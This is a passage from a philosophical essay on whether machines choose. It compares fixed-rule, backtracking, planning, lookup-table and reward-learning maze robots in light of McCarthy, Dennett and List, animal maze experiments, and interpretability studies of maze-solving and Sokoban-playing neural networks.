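Suppose the builder shuts the exit at E, opens one at D1, and gives the robots this information. Two entries change on the planning robot's map. Its program follows the routes again and finds that a left turn at A now leads out, so the robot drives two corridors, S-A-D1.

The fixed-rule robot cannot use the message, because nothing in its program can depend on it. It turns right at A as usual and drives eight corridors (S-A-B-D2-B-E-B-A-D1). It still gets out, but only after visiting all the other dead ends beyond A.

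The message makes no difference to the random or alternating robots either. The backtracking robot does surprisingly well if somebody first wipes off its old marks:

| Robot | Corridors to E before the change | Corridors to D1 after it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 3 | 2 |
| Backtracking, with no marks | 5 | 2 |
| Fixed-rule | 5 | 8 |
| Random, on average | 25/3 | 20/3 |
| Alternating, right turn first | 3 | never arrives |
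| Alternating, left turn first | never arrives | 2 |

The backtracking robot reaches D1 as quickly as the planning robot, but it would have gone there first wherever the exit was. It tries the leftmost unmarked way, and at A that happens to be the corridor to D1. A backtracking robot that started with the rightmost way would take the same eight corridors as the fixed-rule robot. So one fast run is no evidence that a robot compares outcomes. The planning robot is the only one in the table whose turn at A changes because the exit has moved.

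If the builder forgets to wipe off the marks, the backtracking robot's memory makes things worse. The marks correctly show that it took the corridors to D1 and B on its first run. When it comes up from S again, it finds no untried way at A, so it goes back to S. It repeats this forever, although the new exit is one corridor to its left.

The rule that traps it is a situation-action rule. The situation now includes the marks as well as the layout of the fork, but the program still goes directly from the situation to a turn. The alternating robot's program has the same form with less memory. More memory lets a program distinguish more situations and can make its rule much better at solving mazes, but it does not by itself produce a prediction of what a turn would lead to.

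### Maps without comparisons

The planning robot needs both its map and its comparison of outcomes to get to D1 so quickly, but a robot can have the map without the comparison. A builder could store the complete map in the fixed-rule robot and use it only to show the robot's position on a screen. The robot would then have all the planning robot's information, but it would still turn right at A.

Comparing outcomes also doesn't require a record of the past. A chess program can use the rules and the current position to work out where a move would lead, even if nobody has ever reached that position before. McCarthy says that chess programs have free will in his sense, though List disagrees. In the maze, a robot with no map and no memory of earlier runs could use a good camera to look along both corridors from A, work out that one ends in a wall and the other continues, and take the one that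 continues.

In *Prediction Machines*, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, describes how a machine could do this kind of imagining. His hypothetical machine, Seer, has rules that predict the result of an action. It can replace what it currently sees with the predicted scene and continue as if that scene were in front of it. The planning robot's program does something similar when it moves a pointer along the map and checks whether the pointer has reached the exit. It makes the same check it would make on arrival, without moving the robot's wheels.

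One could object that the planning robot also runs on situation-action rules. To follow every route on the map, its program must try a branch, reach a dead end, go back and try another, which is the backtracking robot's rule applied to a drawing. At each step, the processor takes its present state and produces the next one.

In one sense, the planning robot's comparison is also just a series of rule-governed steps. So is any program running on a chip, and so would a brain be if determinism is true. But the backtracking robot tries D1 by going there, while the planning robot tries D1 on its map and can use the outcome at A to go somewhere else. McCarthy and Drescher can accept that rules produce the comparison, as long as the comparison then determines the turn.

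This also means that the planning robot doesn't choose at the fork. It compares the routes while still at S, and at A it only carries out the result. People often do the same. Someone who decides over breakfast to walk to work by the river doesn't need to decide again at the corner.

### The builder's preference

The planning robot takes short routes because its builder wrote a line of code that ranks them above longer ones. The builder may therefore seem to have made the choice, while the robot only did the arithmetic.

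McCarthy's formula does not cover where preferences come from. He leaves aside a substantial theory of Prefers and stipulates that greedy John wants money. On this account, the preference only has to exist and rank the results. People also start with preferences they did not pick, such as a liking for sweet food or a dislike of pain, and they still choose what to eat.

The two robots' builders also made different decisions. The fixed-rule robot's builder decided that it would turn right at A when coming from S, whatever lay beyond, while the planning robot's builder decided that it would take the shortest way out. The planning robot's turns also depend on the map, so its builder may not know what it will do in a maze that somebody else has drawn. If the builder reversed the robot's preference so that it tried to stay in the maze, it would use the same predictions to move away from the exit.

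This supports the claim that the planning robot's program makes the selection. It does not show that the robot wants to get out or would care if it failed. Anyone who thinks choosing requires caring about the outcome will find that missing from McCarthy's formula.

McCarthy and Dennett also disagree about how complex such a system has to be. According to McCarthy, Dennett makes free will depend on complexity. McCarthy thought it would be interesting to design the simplest possible system with free will, and he suggested greedy John might be close. The planning robot is a little more complicated than greedy John, so it passes McCarthy's test easily. It has also gained the "consideration" that Merriam-Webster's first definition of *choose* requires, if following and ranking routes on a map counts as considering them.

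There are different ways to rank them. A simpler program could search the map from left to right and stop at the first route that leads out. In the maze with the loop at C, it would stop at S-C-A-B-E, which has four corridors, without finding S-C-B-E, which has three. It would still prefer getting out to reaching a dead end, so it would satisfy McCarthy's formula. But as the philosopher John Pollock explains in *Evaluative Cognition*, a plan that achieves its goal isn't automatically a good plan, because it also has side effects, and some of these are undesirable. A program that ignores the extra corridor chooses badly, but it still seems to be choosing.

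### Untried ways first

The backtracking robot's rule seems to involve an evaluation. Untried corridors are worth trying because one of them may lead to the exit, while a corridor with two marks has already led nowhere. So the robot appears to prefer some corridors to others, and for a good reason.

McCarthy considers a version of his theory that might let it in. Instead of ranking the results of two actions, the actor ranks the actions themselves:

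```
Choose-action(actor, a1, a2, s) =
    if Prefers-action(actor, a1, a2, s)
    then a1 else a2
```

The backtracking robot and the fixed-rule robot fit this formula equally well. We can say that the backtracking robot prefers untried ways to tried ones, and that the fixed-rule robot prefers right to straight ahead and straight ahead to left. We can rewrite almost any situation-action rule as a preference among actions, just as we can describe all five robots with a choice function. McCarthy had doubts about this version because he could not see how to represent ordinary preferences between actions except as preferences between their results.

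His doubt seems justified here. Trémaux preferred unmarked corridors because of where they might lead. The robot follows the same rule but doesn't have that reason for it. When the exit moves to D1 and the old marks stay on the floor, the reason no longer applies, but the robot still follows the rule.

Minsky describes how such rules might be built into animals. *Part V. Levels of Mental Activities* lists reactions such as turning away from a light that is too bright. These are usually good things to do, and in a species that evolved them, natural selection has in effect served as the evaluation. Minsky notes that a rule of eating whenever food is in sight would make us eat everything we saw, so the rule must also require hunger. The result is still a rule that makes the action depend on what the animal needs, without any prediction of what eating would do.

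A defender of the backtracking robot can answer that its marks carry information about results, since two marks on a corridor mean that the robot has finished with everything beyond it. Suppose a programmer rewrites the program to store "dead end" for a corridor with two marks and "possible exit" for one with none, and to always take the corridor with the better description. The robot would make the same turns as before and would satisfy McCarthy's original formula, although the change might take only a few lines of code.

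If the descriptions only replace the marks, it is hard to believe that the new lines have turned the robot into a chooser. The descriptions matter when the program can use them with a different preference. Suppose the builder wants the robot to park out of the others' way, so a dead end is now the best place. A robot with "dead end" stored for D1 can go straight there if its program can rank the same results in a new order. The original backtracking robot cannot, because its marks only record where not to go. The planning robot can, using the map it already has.

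So McCarthy's division into two parts affects what a robot can do. The predictions have to be separate enough from the preferences that one can change while the other stays the same. Real programs may separate them only partly, which McCarthy's yes-or-no formula doesn't capture. For example, a program might be able to re-rank dead ends and exits but not account for a flooded corridor.

### Animals and habits

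McCarthy thought that almost no animal behaviour meets his condition, and that people often act without meeting it too. A blink protects the eye, but he does not count it as an exercise of free will. Weighing what lies beyond some bushes against the risk of a scratched eye, before deciding whether to push through them, would count. We even train ourselves to react in situations where we once had to compare outcomes.

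He had little evidence for the claim about animals. He called his view of frogs a "prejudice", mentioned a colleague who disagreed about dogs, and reported Dennett's remark that recent experiments suggested apes sometimes compare consequences. He proposed experiments but had no results of his own. The theory could still be right about what choosing is even if many animals do it.

The claim also depends on how we classify learning from rewards. A maze robot could work like the model that Belkaid and colleagues fitted to their mice, learning a value for each action from past rewards. After enough runs to E, it would have a high value for turning right at A and a low one for turning left, but it would not predict that a right turn leads to B. If the builder moved the exit to D1 and told the robot, it would keep turning right until enough unrewarded runs had lowered the value of that turn.

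On McCarthy's account, this robot doesn't choose, because it ranks actions rather than their results. But it ranks them by how its own past turns worked out, which neither the fixed-rule robot nor the backtracking robot does. If animals mostly learn this way, McCarthy's "almost no" may be right about predicting outcomes but too harsh about choosing. Similarly, a person might always take the same path because it has usually been pleasant. Most of us would say this person chooses the path, at least on days when they could easily have thought about where the other one goes.

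## Can anyone tell from the robot's behaviour?

Someone who takes the same path every day out of habit and someone who compares the paths afresh each morning may walk the same route. McCarthy made this point with two programs that play tic-tac-toe. The usual program considers its possible moves and what each would lead to. But the game has so few positions that a second program could look up a stored move for each one. The two programs would play every game alike. McCarthy credited only the first with free will in his sense, so for him it depends on a system's structure and not just on its behaviour.

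A lookup table could in principle produce the same behaviour as comparing outcomes, but McCarthy still expected experiments to show whether animals compare outcomes, because such tables soon become too large to store. Ken Thompson built chess programs that looked up their moves in endgames with five or fewer pieces, but McCarthy thought a table for the full game was infeasible. He conjectured that any successful program for the full game must compare outcomes.

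### A table for the maze

A lookup table is a stored list that gives an action for every situation, with no calculation at the moment of acting. To make one for the small maze, a builder could run the planning robot's program once for each place where the exit might be and write down the turns:

| Exit at | Turn at A | Turn at B |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | left | none needed |
| D2 | right | right |
| E | right | left |

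Suppose a table robot carries this list. When somebody tells it that the exit has moved from E to D1, it reads the first row instead of the last and drives S-A-D1, as the planning robot does. Moving the exit distinguished the planning robot from the other four, but it doesn't distinguish the planning robot from the table robot. The 3pi's shortened list, RL, amounts to a table with only the last row.

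The more changes the table must cover, the more rows it needs. If any combination of the three exits can be open, with at least one open at all times, the table needs seven rows. If each of the five corridors can also be blocked or clear, each of those seven rows becomes 32, for a total of 224. Every further corridor at least doubles the number. With 50 corridors, the blockages alone give more than a thousand trillion combinations.

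The builder could prepare for a single moved exit much more easily. In a maze with 1,000 junctions, the builder could store which corridor to take from each junction towards each destination. These million or so entries would fit on a cheap memory chip. A robot could therefore pass every test with a moved exit, even in quite a large maze, without comparing anything.

A table covering every possible maze would be far larger. Shannon's board of 25 squares has 40 places where a partition can stand between two squares, so it allows 2⁴⁰ layouts, or about 1.1 trillion. With any square as the start and any as the goal, the table would need about 690 trillion entries. A computer filling in a million entries a second would take 22 years. The planning robot can handle any of these mazes with the same short program and a 40-bit map of the maze.

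A programmer could shrink the table, because many entries are the same. A partition in a far corner, for example, rarely affects the first move. But if the program fills in the missing entries by working out where the corridors lead, it is planning again.

The table robot's turns come from a comparison that the planning program made when it filled in the rows. The planning robot also finishes comparing before it leaves S, so if a robot wrote the table for its own later use, it is natural to say that it chose in advance. If a computer in a factory wrote the table, the selection took place in the factory.

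### Changing the goal, the route or the reward

An experimenter who cannot look inside a robot can still change something and watch what the robot does next. The first run after the change is the most informative, because later runs may only show what the robot learned from the first.

Blocking a route works best in a maze with a loop. In the maze with the extra fork at C, the planning robot drives S-C-B-E. If someone blocks the corridor from C to B and updates the map, the robot drives S-C-A-B-E, which is one corridor longer. A robot that only replays the old turns will try to turn right at C and meet a wall.

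A different test is to make the reward worthless. Suppose a planning robot's program ranks places by the charge they offer, and the robot goes to E for the battery charger there. If the charger breaks and the robot receives this information, its program no longer ranks E above a dead end. The robot that learns values for its turns will at first still turn right at A.

Psychologists have used similar changes with rats. Tolman and Honzik (1930) ran three groups of hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 T-shaped forks. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and the third found it only from the eleventh day. Until then, the third group made far more errors than the group that always found food, but the day after it first found food, its errors fell to about that group's level. The rats had evidently learned a good deal about the maze without showing it, which psychologists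 call latent learning.

A rat that valued turns only by the food they had led to should have improved more slowly, because one meal provides little information about which way to turn at the first of 14 forks. But leaving the maze at the end of each run may have been a small reward. The result is also better evidence of what the rats had learned than of how they used it.

Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Then, away from the lever, they gave some of the rats an aversion to the pellets with an injection that made them ill after eating. When the lever came back, it delivered nothing, so no rat could learn during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant. The rats with the aversion still pressed less than the others, as one would expect if they pressed because of what they expected to get, and not merely because pressing had been rewarded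 before.

Practice can remove the effect. Adams (1982) found it in rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing a lever, but not in rats that had earned 500. Both groups had done the same task for the same food, and the difference appeared only after the food's value changed. One successful test therefore cannot show that an animal always compares outcomes, even in the same task.

### Six baffles and an ape

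McCarthy proposed an experiment that takes the size of the table into account. An ape moves a lever to the left or right, which pushes a prize off a shelf on that side. The prize hits a baffle, which deflects it to either the ape or a rival. The ape can see the whole apparatus before it moves the lever.

With one baffle, the ape might simply learn which way to move the lever for each setting. McCarthy therefore suggested six baffles, each with two settings, which gives 64 combinations. The experimenter trains the ape on 32 of them and then presents the other 32. If it succeeds on these without further trial and error, McCarthy thought it reasonable to conclude that the ape can predict the bounces.

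An ape that had only memorised the first 32 combinations would have to guess the other 32. Its chance of guessing them all correctly is one in 2³², or about one in four billion. This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for success, but the ape could still use a short cut. If only the last baffle decided who got the prize, the ape could ignore the other five. If each baffle either reversed the prize's direction or left it alone, the ape would only need to notice whether the number of reversals was odd or even. The experimenter would have to arrange the baffles so that no such easy rule gave the answer.

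Likewise, a robot's success in many mazes that its builder could not have listed is good evidence that it isn't using a lookup table, even though a big enough table could always produce the same turns.

### Pausing at the fork

Rats sometimes pause at a fork and look one way and then the other. *A Robotic Approach to Understanding the Role and the Mechanism* recounts how Tolman saw rats do this in front of two doors, a black one leading to a reward and a white one leading to an empty room. They moved their heads from door to door more often early in learning than after their performance had settled. Psychologists call the behaviour vicarious trial and error, on the idea that the rat is trying the doors in its head.

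A pause alone proves little, because a builder could make the fixed-rule robot stop at A, swing its camera from side to side for three seconds and then turn right as usual. When the rats pause is more informative. *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* measured pausing and head-turning at two successive choice points on a track. At the first, rats paused and turned their heads significantly more on eight of the first ten laps than after lap 50. There was no significant difference from lap 10 to lap 50. *Corrigendum* (Hasz and Redish, 2018), which corrects the paper's abstract, reports that pausing at the second choice point increased only after an unexpected transition in the task.

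Rats therefore pause when they have most to gain from thinking. But a robot could have a rule to pause wherever its surroundings were new or surprising, and then turn right. To find out what happens during the pause, researchers have studied the hippocampus, a brain region rats need for many tasks involving places. In *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making*, Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012) found that damage to the hippocampus made rats less accurate when the location of a reward kept changing. Rats without the damage looked back and forth more before they had located the reward than on later trials.

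The hippocampus contains place cells, neurons that each fire mainly when the animal is in a particular spot. A computer can estimate the animal's position from the firing of many place cells at once. Johnson and Redish (2007) did this with rats on mazes built from T-shaped forks. When a rat paused at a difficult fork, the estimated position moved ahead of its body, down one arm and then the other, much like the pointer on the planning robot's map.

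However, the sweeps suggest only that the rat's brain represented both paths, not that it evaluated and compared what lay at the end of each, or that this determined which way the rat turned. Damaging the hippocampus can't settle the question either, because it also affects the rat's memory for places.

Brain activity that predicts a rat's turn doesn't by itself show that the rat compared its options. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* reports that activity in both regions predicted whether a rat would go left or right while it was still on the stem shared by both routes. This is consistent with the rat having already decided, but the alternating robot's single bit also predicts its next turn, perfectly and all the way along the corridor, and the robot sets that bit without comparing the routes.

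The activity also doesn't have to represent the goal. In *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations*, six rats ran four routes, two of which led to the same place. Place cells fired differently on those two routes. The experimenters could still work out from this activity where a rat was going, because each route led to only one place.

### Editing a trained network

Anyone can read the five robots' programs. Neural networks are harder to understand, because training adjusts millions of numbers and nobody writes down a rule for what to do at a fork. They are easier to study than rats in one way, because researchers can change any internal value and run the same maze again.

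Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with 3.5 million adjustable numbers that moves a simulated mouse through mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the empty corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two destinations required different turns, they used three distances to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese, and were right 82.4 per cent of the time. Always predicting that it would reach the cheese was right 71.4 per cent of the time.

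The researchers also looked at the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from the picture of the maze to a move. At one stage there are 32,768 activations, in 128 grids that correspond to the maze. In eleven of these grids, high values marked the location of the cheese. The researchers replaced those eleven with the same grids computed for another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

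Raising a single activation was often enough to send the mouse towards the matching part of the maze. This did not work everywhere, and moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. The study found something in the network that works like a destination, but did not show that the network compares routes to it. A robot could head towards a marked spot by following a fairly simple rule.

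Two later studies looked for the comparison itself. Both used a kind of network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so one bad push can make the level unsolvable. The training was model-free, meaning the engineers did not supply a model of what each move would lead to. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that such a network plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

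For the first requirement, the researchers trained probes, simple programs that each read one specific fact from a network's activations. For each square of the puzzle, the probes read the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows, these directions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers held the player still for five steps, the routes predicted its later moves more accurately, as though the network had used the extra time to improve them.

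The researchers tested the third requirement on levels with a short route and a long one, where the player takes the short one by default. They added values to the network's activations that marked the short route as one the player would never use and pointed it towards the long one. When they did this at the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8 per cent of runs, compared with 27.8 per cent when they added random values of similar size. In levels where the aim was to send a box the long way, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent. Edits to a box's route were much less reliable at the first layer, where they worked in 56.2 per cent of runs, compared with 31.5 per cent for random values.

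Flipping the alternating robot's bit would also change where it goes, so these edits alone do not show planning. The second requirement, evaluation, matters most here, and Bush and colleagues' evidence for it was mainly examples. In one, the arrows first traced an obvious but blocked route, then shifted to a longer one that worked.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how such a revision happens. They found the routes directly in 59 of the network's 96 grids of activations. Erasing what those grids had carried over from earlier steps lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by only 10.5 per cent.

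According to their analysis, the network extends routes one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces negative values, which travel back along a route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it. When two routes compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. If they are equally good, a slight bias in the network determines the outcome, much as the planning robot's program selects the route that bears left first.

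Before the player moves, the network represents where pushes would lead and discards routes that fail, so it does more than follow a situation-action rule. But it does not appear to rank routes by length. Although training penalised every step, Taufeeque and colleagues found no record of length in the route activations. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route joins up first. Water poured in at a maze's exit would also reach S first by the shortest route, without anything comparing the lengths. The network falls between the planning robot and the water. Moving a target changes its plan, as it would the planning robot's, but its preference for short routes comes from how the plan grows.

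Researchers disagree about how much all this establishes. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) objects that Bush and colleagues tested their probes on simple levels, most of which do not need long-term plans. Taufeeque and colleagues add that probes also pick up activations that merely accompany a plan. Editing the network through a probe for the player's movement changed its next move as intended in 20.7 per cent of cases, while editing the grids directly did so in 53.2 per cent. They also claim that their network is a mesa-optimizer, a system that has learned to pursue a goal by internal reasoning. The mechanism alone does not fully support this claim, because they found only parts of a model of what moves lead to. Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

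*From Pixels to BFS* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 found the shortest path in 96 per cent of maze pictures and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 79 per cent, but concludes that high accuracy does not imply visual planning. The models turned each picture into a grid of text and then listed paths step by step. This may still be planning, because the planning robot's program also follows paths on a grid and rejects the ones that fail. The models gave up when a path was too long for the space they had, which suggests that they used the written steps to solve the mazes.

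### Would it have acted differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) instead defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions came to have different effects. A policy is the rule that gives an action for each thing the system might register.

Their example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. The mouse's chances of getting it are:

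```
go right:  0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
go left:   0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30
```

The mouse should go right. The two chances swap if the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or if the cheese stays put but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times in four. A mouse that knows about either change should set off to the left. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not change shape if the pipe were wider, so by this definition it is not an agent, even if it stops the water well.

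Kenton and colleagues also check that the system adapts because of what its actions bring about. If the mouse's moves no longer affected where it ended up, moving the cheese should not change the mouse's policy. This check excludes a robot that simply turns left whenever it detects that something has moved.

To apply the test in the maze, suppose a builder crosses the steering wires, so that a command to go right sends the robot left, and gives the robots this information. The fixed-rule robot's program still commands a right turn at A, and the robot ends up in D1. The random, alternating and backtracking robots also keep following their rules. The planning robot commands a left turn, goes right and gets out, provided its program can store the fact about the wires. If it can store only the map, it will adapt to a moved exit but not to crossed wires. So the result can depend on which change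 the experimenter tries.

The definition also differs from McCarthy's in two cases. The table robot meets it for every change that its table covers, because the definition concerns what a system would do, not how. The robot that learns values for its turns also meets it, because the definition lets a system find out about a change through repeated trials. This robot will stop turning right at A once that turn is no longer rewarded, although it never predicts where a turn leads.

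Kenton and colleagues point out that whether a system is an agent may depend on whether we count the process that created it. If someone changed a heater so that it cooled the room, a thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat counts as an agent only together with its design process. Similarly, the fixed-rule robot is not an agent by itself, though it may be one together with its builder. A network that no longer learns after training is also not an agent unless we count the training.

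Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, turned this definition into three conditions, each a matter of degree. A system must generate actions towards some objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. The second condition makes the robot's internal structure relevant again. The table robot fails it because a table that lists only turns does not represent what they lead to. The robot that learns only how much reward each turn has brought fails it for the same reason. The planning robot meets all three conditions modestly.

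### Rules that change themselves

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look for something else, a rule that changes as a result of what the system has done. They divide systems into three classes. Class I systems react without memory. Class II systems have internal states but transform their input by a fixed rule. In Class III the rule itself changes:

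```
response now = rule now (input now)
next rule    = update (rule now, response now)
```

Their equations also add random noise to each response, which the two lines above leave out. In their view, a system must be in Class III to be an agent, but that alone is not enough.

The fixed-rule robot has no memory, which puts it in Class I, and so does the random robot if we treat the toss as noise. The alternating and backtracking robots have memory and fixed rules, so they belong in Class II. More surprisingly, the planning robot belongs there too. Its map and destination can change, but it always processes them in the same way. The robot that learns from rewards reaches Class III, because each run can alter which turn it will make next time. The three tests therefore sort the robots quite differently:

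| Robot | Compares outcomes | Adapts if its moves have new effects | Changes its own rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule, random, alternating, backtracking | no | no | no |
| Planning | yes | yes, if it can store the change | no |
| Table | no | yes, if the table covers the change | no |
| Learning from rewards | no | yes, after enough runs | yes |

Agency does not seem to require the property in the last column. A robot that compares routes on a new map every morning is no less an agent because its method of comparison stays the same. People also keep some methods of deciding for years. Kagan and colleagues might answer that people can still revise their methods, whereas the planning robot cannot.

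The boundary between a changing state and a changing rule is also unclear. One can describe the alternating robot as having either one fixed rule and a bit of memory, or two rules, "prefer left" and "prefer right", with each turn replacing one with the other. The second description fits the two lines above, but it would also put a flashing bicycle light in Class III. Kagan and colleagues have a similar difficulty with thermostats, since they list simple on/off ones as examples of both Class I and Class II.

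Their measurements help somewhat. The researchers fed a repeating signal into a simulation of each class and compared input with output. The Class I device responded immediately and always in the same way. The Class II device's response lagged and depended on the recent past, but it traced the same loop on every cycle. The Class III device's loop gradually shifted. The alternating robot would repeat its pattern forever at identical forks, so it belongs in Class II after all.

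Kagan and colleagues argue that behaviour is a poor guide to agency because it can mislead us about what goes on inside a system. But these measurements also use only the system's inputs and outputs. A builder could record the Class III device's drifting responses to a signal and play them back from a table whenever that signal arrived, and the loop would shift in exactly the same way.

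## Is choosing a fact about the robot or about the explanation?

If a planner, a stored table and a recording can all produce the same behaviour, looking inside them is the obvious way to find out which of them chooses. Daniel Dennett started instead with a person trying to predict what a system will do. This person can take the physical stance and work from the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up. They can take the design stance and assume that the system will work as its designer intended. Or they can take the intentional stance, treat the system as a rational agent and ask what it would do given its supposed beliefs and desires.

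*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) quotes Dennett's view that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is by definition an intentional system. An observer who takes this view need not find a belief in the machinery.

### Two descriptions of a thermostat

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three of Dennett's examples, including a falling stone and a thermostat. Someone who says that the stone wants to reach the ground must still explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the path directly. Dennett considers the thermostat the simplest artefact that can support the intentional stance. It can be described as a reactive device ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or as an agent ("keep the room close to the setting"), and neither description is much simpler than the other.

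Orseau and colleagues illustrate Dennett's game-playing computer with the policy network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal. McCarthy requires a chooser to compare the results of its actions, which the network doesn't do, so the intentional stance can suit a system that his theory excludes.

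An observer could say that the fixed-rule robot wants to get out and believes that the exit always lies to the right. This description predicts the robot's turns correctly, but the supposed belief only restates the rule, and the robot turns right even if somebody tells it that the exit is on the left. Describing beliefs and goals is much more useful with the planning robot. Someone who knows that it has a map and wants the shortest way out can predict its route through a maze they have just drawn, without reading its program.

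### Christian List's test

List developed the intentional stance into a test for free will, meaning the capacity to choose and control one's actions. To pass, a system must act towards goals based on states such as beliefs and desires. It must sometimes have more than one course of action open to it, and its beliefs and desires must make the difference to what it does. In an earlier draft of the same paper, from late 2024, List proposed that a system has free will if viewing it this way is "explanatorily indispensable" for understanding and predicting its behaviour.

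List's argument starts from the sciences of human behaviour. Political scientists explain a vote by describing the parties on offer, the voter's preferences and the choice the voter made on that basis. In The Brains Blog's *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, he compares this with physics, where physicists accept that fields are real because their best theories require them. He thinks we have the same kind of reason to accept that people choose.

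The planning robot does well on control. When it turns left at B, its destination, E, is the state that makes the difference. If its destination had been D2, it would have turned right, and if it had been D1, the robot would never have come to B. But with E as its destination, it would still have turned left if the battery had been lower or the chip had stored the map at a different address. No single voltage in the chip has this steady connection with the turn, so the destination explains the turn better than the voltages do.

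### Open at one level, fixed at another

Whether the planning robot has alternatives is harder to settle. McCarthy and Hayes's definition of "can" implies that even the fixed-rule robot can enter D1, because some sequence of motor signals would take it there. List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, finds such definitions too permissive. Someone might have an obsession so deep that they could never try to do anything else. Perhaps they would succeed if they tried, but we would not say that they can do otherwise. For List, an agent can do otherwise only if more than one future is possible for it as things stand.

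That seems impossible if determinism is true. List answers that the number of possible futures depends on how finely we describe the present. His post on The Brains Blog illustrates this with a diagram of a system at six successive times. Each dot is a complete state of the system, and the lines between dots never branch, so the system is deterministic. He then lays a grid over the diagram and treats all the dots in a cell as one coarse state, much as a single temperature covers many arrangements of molecules. Lines that start in the same cell can lead to different cells, so the history of the coarse states does branch.

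The alternating robot shows the same effect. Its complete state on arriving at A from S includes its one bit of memory, and that fixes the next move:

| Complete state | Next place | Coarse state | Next place |
|---|---|---|---|
| At A from S, left turn due | D1 | At A from S | D1 or B |
| At A from S, right turn due | B | At A from S | D1 or B |

Jesús Zamora objected in a comment on the post that this shows only that the coarse description is incomplete. A weather map does not settle whether it will rain tomorrow, but that does not mean the atmosphere has two possible futures. List had already argued in the post that a level is indeterministic if the states at that level do not fix what comes next, regardless of the finer states. He added that there might be no lowest level at which to settle the question finally.

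For the alternating robot, Zamora is surely right. The future branches in the right-hand columns only because those columns leave out the bit, which is needed to explain the turn. List can agree, since he relies on the level that our best explanations use, and those explanations include the bit.

But the same reasoning raises a problem for the planning robot. The best explanation of its route includes its map, its destination and its preference for short routes, which together leave only one possible run. List concedes that free will is not compatible with determinism at the level of agency. He also writes that by indeterminism he means having several options, and the robot's program does consider three routes, although only one can result. If considering several options is enough, the robot has alternatives, but so would an agent whose beliefs and desires fixed every action. The robot has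 no alternatives if more than one future must be possible given the agent's beliefs and desires. People may have alternatives by this second standard, because the same beliefs and desires can go with many different brain states, some of which might lead to a different action.

Gebharter (2019) argues in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon* that the approach fails for people too. Gebharter builds a probabilistic model from assumptions List is committed to, and concludes that physical determinism does rule out doing otherwise at the level of agency.

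### The chess program

McCarthy and List disagree about whether chess programs have free will. McCarthy credits them with a minimal kind because they compare moves by their results. List accepts that we can describe a chess program as selecting the move that scores best on an objective function, a formula that rates positions. But we can also describe it as a system whose states are board positions and whose rule gives one next position for each. This description mentions no options or choice, and it seems to him to explain the moves equally well. He concludes that ascribing free will to the program would be an over-interpretation.

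In the small maze, the three-row lookup table covers everything the planning robot does, and the table contains only lefts and rights. By List's 2024 test, the planning robot does not choose there either.

List raises a reservation about his own argument in a footnote. If we need the objective function to define the rule for the next position, he writes, one might argue that we haven't really got rid of the language of choice. This problem becomes serious in bigger mazes, because a table of lefts and rights for every maze on Shannon's board would be impractically large. We can state the rule briefly by saying that the robot takes the next step on a shortest route to its destination, but this brings back the destination and the ranking of routes.

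A defender of List could reply that physicists often describe a ray of light as taking the quickest path between two points, and nobody thinks light chooses. So a goal in the shortest description does not prove that there is a chooser. But the planning robot's program works out the slower route to D1 and rejects it, and nothing in a ray of light does this. The difference favours McCarthy, because it concerns what happens inside the robot and not how briefly we can describe it.

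### Reading the code

List's 2024 wording suggests that a robot could stop choosing once somebody understands its code. He allows that an AI system might have free will if it is too complex for a purely non-intentional explanation. But a system can be too complex for one person and not for another. A visitor watching the planning robot may be able to predict it only from its goal, while the builder can read the program. On List's wording, the Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed would have been a better candidate for choosing before they worked out how it revises its plans.

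Publishing a paper about a network seems unlikely to take away its ability to choose. We also would not say that people had stopped choosing if neuroscientists learned to predict every movement from the brain.

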